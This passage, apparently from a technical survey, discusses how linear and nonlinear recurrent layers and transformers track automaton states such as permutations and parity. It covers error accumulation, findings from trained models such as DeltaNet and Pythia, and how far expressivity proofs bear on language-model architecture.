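Even a nearly perfect solution can fail on a long input if small errors add up. Chung and colleagues prove that a linear recurrence has no way to remove the errors that matter most. Suppose that a layer represents each state $g$ of an automaton by a vector $c_g$, and that some sequence of tokens, such as the same swap twice, returns every state to itself. Over the whole sequence, the layer applies a single map $h\mapsto hA+b$. If this map returns every $c_g$ exactly, subtracting the equations for two states gives

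$$(c_g-c_{g'})\,A=c_g-c_{g'} .$$

$A$ therefore leaves every difference between two codes unchanged. An error that moves the state from one code towards another is a multiple of their difference, so $A$ leaves it unchanged too. The MLP after the layer can round the output to the nearest code, but it can't put the rounded value back into the layer's state.

A nonlinear update can reduce small errors in the state. To compute parity, a network can hold a number near 0.96 or $-0.96$ and apply $h\mapsto-\tanh(2h)$ at each 1 and $h\mapsto\tanh(2h)$ at each 0. Each step then shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size.

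How soon a linear layer fails depends on whether its errors point the same way. If two codes are one unit apart and every token pushes the state 0.001 towards the wrong one, the state reaches the midpoint after 500 tokens. Independent errors of the same size and random sign would typically take about 250,000 tokens. A token that sends every state to the same next state clears the error, because $A$ must then map all differences between codes to zero. Permutation tasks are an especially hard test because they have no such tokens.

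Chung and colleagues trained 13 kinds of recurrent model on three small groups, with sequences of up to 60 tokens. Both nonlinear models stayed above 90% accuracy at 1,000 tokens on every task. On the three-object task, Gated DeltaNet failed to learn with one layer and reached 200 tokens with two. Gated DeltaProduct reached 400 tokens with one layer and 200 with two. Each result is the best from several settings and random starts. But one linear model with dense matrices reached 1,000 tokens, so being unable to correct errors doesn't always cause failure at practical lengths.

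The team could also predict when a linear model would fail. They divided the typical distance between a state and the centre of its group by the distance between the two nearest centres. At the longest length each model could handle, this ratio was typically about 0.97, so neighbouring groups had begun to overlap.

The four-layer proof avoids this problem by assuming exact swaps and copies. A trained layer's keys and removal strengths are only approximately right, and the proof includes no estimate of how long the result would stay readable despite these errors.

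### What trained models do instead

Transformers that learn to track permutations seem to use a method already known from theory, though not always the one that needs the fewest layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to report the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 permutations. To find out how the models did it, they replaced some internal vectors with vectors from a different input and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained simple classifiers to read the arrangement from each layer.

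Some models used the doubling method from Liu and colleagues' proof, in which each layer covers twice as much text as the one before. Others first computed whether the overall permutation was odd or even, and then the rest by a similar doubling. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model tracked the objects one step at a time, or that any used the method that exists for three objects, whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the text.

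Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences up to about the training length and much less accurate on longer ones. Models that used plain doubling generally did better on longer sequences. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn plain doubling, while those trained from scratch tended to start with odd or even. GPT-2 models split about evenly. The tests can rule out a method more easily than they can confirm one. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use these mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language.

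There is similar evidence for recurrent models. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a DeltaNet with 280 million parameters on Python sessions that rearrange five variables and occasionally print some of them. In one head of layer 12, the removal strength was nearly always 2, which makes the update a reflection, and the keys occupied unusually few dimensions. Limiting that head to non-negative eigenvalues sharply reduced accuracy, but doing the same to any other head in the layer made no difference.

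This is much closer to the simple one-layer method for swaps than to the four-layer construction. Python code takes many tokens to rearrange five variables, so the head can make several reflections for each permutation. The earlier measurements of DeltaProduct also showed near-exact reflections in a low-dimensional space.

Nobody appears to have found, or looked for, a ring buffer or a block factorisation in trained weights. Both should be easy to recognise. In a ring buffer, the keys would repeat in a fixed cycle that depends on position, not on the tokens. With block factorisation, changing a token would leave the last layer's transition matrices unchanged until the next block began. Training is unlikely to produce either if the model can apply each update as it arrives.

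### What the proofs are good for

Negative eigenvalues are the clearest case of a proof improving an architecture. Grazzi and colleagues proved that certain recurrent models cannot compute parity, which showed designers that they should allow negative eigenvalues. Merrill and colleagues did so in Olmo Hybrid because it increases what the model can compute in theory.

Proofs about what a model can do have also predicted some results of training. Lizaire and colleagues found that deeper recurrent networks learned to copy tokens from further back, as their theory predicts. Shakerinava and colleagues found that Mamba with negative eigenvalues failed to learn a commutative group with one layer but learned it with two.

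The benefit for ordinary language modelling is less certain. *Flash PD-SSM* cites better predictions on code and mathematics as a practical reason to improve state tracking, but Siems and colleagues call the gains on real tasks modest. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge in the Olmo Hybrid paper that it isn't obvious why solving particular formal problems should raise scores on a test such as MMLU. They argue on theoretical grounds that a more expressive architecture can learn more efficiently even on unrelated tasks. But their main comparison replaces whole attention layers with recurrent ones, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from state tracking.

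Real programs also differ from the automata in the proofs because a reader often can't see every update. Siems and colleagues give the example of a program that swaps $a$ and $b$ if a random number is below 0.5. After that line, the best a model can do is give each order a probability of 1/2. If the program then prints $a$ and its value hasn't changed, the model should raise the probability of the original order to 1.

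A linear layer can set the first probability to 0, but it can't double the other, because the factor needed depends on the state. That probability stays at 1/2, and it halves again each time this happens. After 126 rounds it reaches the smallest normal number in the 16-bit format that Peng and colleagues used for training. Normalisation can rescale the layer's output, but not its state. The four-layer construction for weighted automata by Merrill and colleagues applies to this calculation, but only if the precision can grow with the length of the text.
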